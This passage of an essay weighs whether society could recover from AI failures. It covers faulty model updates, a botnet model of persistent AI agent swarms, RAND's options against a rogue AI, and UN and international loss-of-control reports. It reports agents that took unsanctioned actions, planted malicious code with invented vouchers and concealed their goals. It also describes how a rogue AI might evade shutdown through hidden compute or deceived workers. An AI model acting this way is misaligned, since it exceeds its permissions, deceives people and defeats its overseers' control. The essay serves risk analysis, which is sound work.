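Recovery would otherwise be fairly easy. The developer would reload the previous version, nobody would oppose the repair, and investigators could use models from other companies. Some of the people who took the wrong dose might die, but society could find the cause and correct it.

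Recovery would take longer if the model had been running agents. Programs the agents wrote during those five days would still contain their mistakes after the developer withdrew the model, and customers would have to find the affected code. Recovery would become doubtful only if the fault stayed hidden for months, affected several developers' models, and reached services that had no other way to operate. Even then, the failure would probably resemble a very long CrowdStrike outage. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions that outage in connection with AI taking over the Internet, but the outage is a better guide to a faulty update, because nothing was resisting the repair.

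### A swarm that holds a botnet

Amodei describes a harder case in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He accepts that the economic damage at Hugging Face was minimal, but thinks a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole Internet "with a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow with more powerful AI. His period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

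Amodei's figure of $300 billion is about 0.3 percent of what the world produces in a year, so society could survive a loss of that size. The word "persistent" in his sentence is more worrying than the amount.

Criminals already run very large botnets. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes one made of Android TV devices, which grew from 74,000 machines in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025, when Google dismantled it. Authorities broke up another botnet, which left up to 95,000 vulnerable machines without an operator. Rival criminals rushed to take them over, and one group got more than a quarter of them.

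The model of how worms spread can show when a botnet lasts. It needs one more term, for cleaning up:

di/dt = K·i(1−i) − c·i

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the botnet holds, and K is the number of new machines that each hijacked one takes over per day at the start. The new term uses c, the share of hijacked machines that people clean each day. If K is larger than c, the botnet settles at

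i* = 1 − c/K

Suppose K is 0.5 and people clean 10 percent of the hijacked machines every day. The botnet then settles at 80 percent of the vulnerable machines, however long the clean-up goes on. Cleaning 20 percent a day reduces it only to 60 percent. To get rid of it, people would have to clean more than half of the hijacked machines every day.

Patching is a better remedy, because the botnet can't take back a patched machine. Human criminals mostly reuse known flaws, so their botnets permanently lose machines as owners patch them. But if AI agents kept finding new flaws, patched machines would become vulnerable again. The PHP flaws of 2026 are discouraging, since fixing them took much longer than finding them.

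A lasting botnet would therefore require agents that find flaws faster than people fix them, have enough computing power, and run where their developer can't switch them off. The last condition was missing in July, when the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. Recovery would become doubtful if all three conditions held and the botnet also disrupted the networks people needed for the clean-up.

### RAND's last-resort options

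If an ordinary clean-up failed, governments might consider more drastic steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can destroy electronics on the ground. Covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how well this would work, partly because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce it to a tenth. The pulses would probably severely damage power grids, which people would need more urgently than a well-protected AI system might. Other nuclear powers could also mistake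 the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

A second option is to shut down the Internet. Engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail, so it has no off switch. Stopping traffic at the companies that carry most of it would require controlling nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be more feasible, because American organisations run most of its central servers, but Vermeer doubts this would stop a capable AI. Physically cutting the network would mean disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

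Even a successful Internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from a huge number of computers without using the Internet to coordinate. During the Morris worm outbreak, many sites that disconnected also cut themselves off from the fixes.

The third option is to release other programs against the rogue AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer regards this as speculative, and the programs might also get out of control. A crude example is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

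Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or separating one network from another. Those do much less damage and would be worth trying first if the AI hadn't already spread everywhere.

### Mass death and lasting control

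An AI system that helped cause mass death would do irreversible harm, and so would one that gained lasting control, but the two outcomes would leave people in different positions.

After an engineered epidemic, the survivors could still respond. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but governments, farming and trade carried on. Smallpox would be terrible today because most people born since about 1980 are unvaccinated, but governments keep stocks of the vaccine. Society would probably lose the ability to recover only if an attack killed the people who run essential services faster than others could replace them, or was repeated before countermeasures were ready. An AI that gave one group some help would not be enough to cause this. There would have to be many such groups, or an AI system that kept attacking.

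If an AI system gained lasting control, the failure could be irrecoverable even if few people died. People could not correct the cause if the system could block every attempt to change or remove it. Backups and spare computers would not help if the system could also stop people from using them.

The case of a rogue AI needs the most assumptions. Vermeer imagines one that has some control over important systems, has goals that threaten people on a large scale, and can survive without human maintainers. Today's AI is far from meeting the last condition, because people supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that data centres need. But workers might keep a rogue system running because it deceived or paid them, or because their hospitals and banks depended on it. The need for human labour protects people only if the workers know what is happening and can bear the consequences of stopping.

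### What the international reports say

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause this but were improving in relevant areas.

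Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member UN panel, so the two bodies are not entirely independent. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports that the panel published a preliminary first report on 1 July 2026 and that its first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027. The preliminary report found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

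The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely. Nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either, but airlines have long records of how often crashes happen. No such record exists for highly capable AI, and the panel points out that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it.

In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, which it summarises in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief counts any inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system as loss of control. This definition is broader than the February report's because the loss needn't last. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents in July under the UN definition, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that it did. The incident doesn't meet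 the February definition because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing.

The panel sees neglect of basic security as the immediate lesson of the incident. It is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says its uncertainty is not evidence that AI will remain controllable.

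### The case that society would recover

The best argument for recovery starts with the concentration of AI hardware in two countries. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, so their governments could reach most of it. A botnet of television boxes can flood websites with traffic, but it presumably couldn't run the most capable models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that advanced chips are scarce and that AI agents would need human help to get many more.

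Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the Internet runs on millions of routers from different makers and has "no central switch to flip". People would also have their own AI systems, which could find and repair flaws. A misaligned system might also face rivals that didn't share its aims.

Finally, people would probably get warnings. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August 2026, although greater attention may explain some of the recent increase. In one British government test, agents took unsanctioned actions on the Internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, much as somebody had done with XZ Utils, but this time the maintainer refused. When the testers noticed unusual data transfers, they stopped the runs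 and isolated the machines within an hour.

People who are more worried reply that hardware is a bottleneck only if someone knows which machines to switch off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, points out that agents might get computing power from a company that didn't know what it was hosting. Their developer then couldn't unplug them. Switching off every large data centre would stop the agents, but also the AI that defenders and hospitals were using. The Internet also has no central switch, which makes it hard for an AI to take over but just as hard for people to shut down.

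Governments may also have little time to prepare. The UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if a government took two years to write and test an emergency plan, AI systems would by the end be handling tasks 11 to 64 times as complex.

Optimists have a good answer to some of this, which is that people don't have to stop every agent at once because slowing a swarm can be enough. In the botnet model, where people clean 20 percent of the hijacked machines each day, halving the rate of spread from 0.5 to 0.25 shrinks the botnet from 60 percent of vulnerable machines to 20 percent. If the rate fell below 0.2, the botnet would die out. Taking away part of the agents' computing power could therefore help a lot even if some agents kept running.

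Existing protections could also be improved considerably. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than to extraordinary ability in the agents. US banks are already restricting what their agents can reach, and India's central bank has proposed that banks be able to switch off their models. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) recommends making resilience the main aim of AI policy, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

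This answer works well for faulty updates and fairly well for botnets, where people can act while the damage is still growing. It works less well against a system that does nothing alarming until it can prevent people from responding. Those in charge can easily cut the power to a data centre if they still control the building, but they could take too long to decide to do it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.
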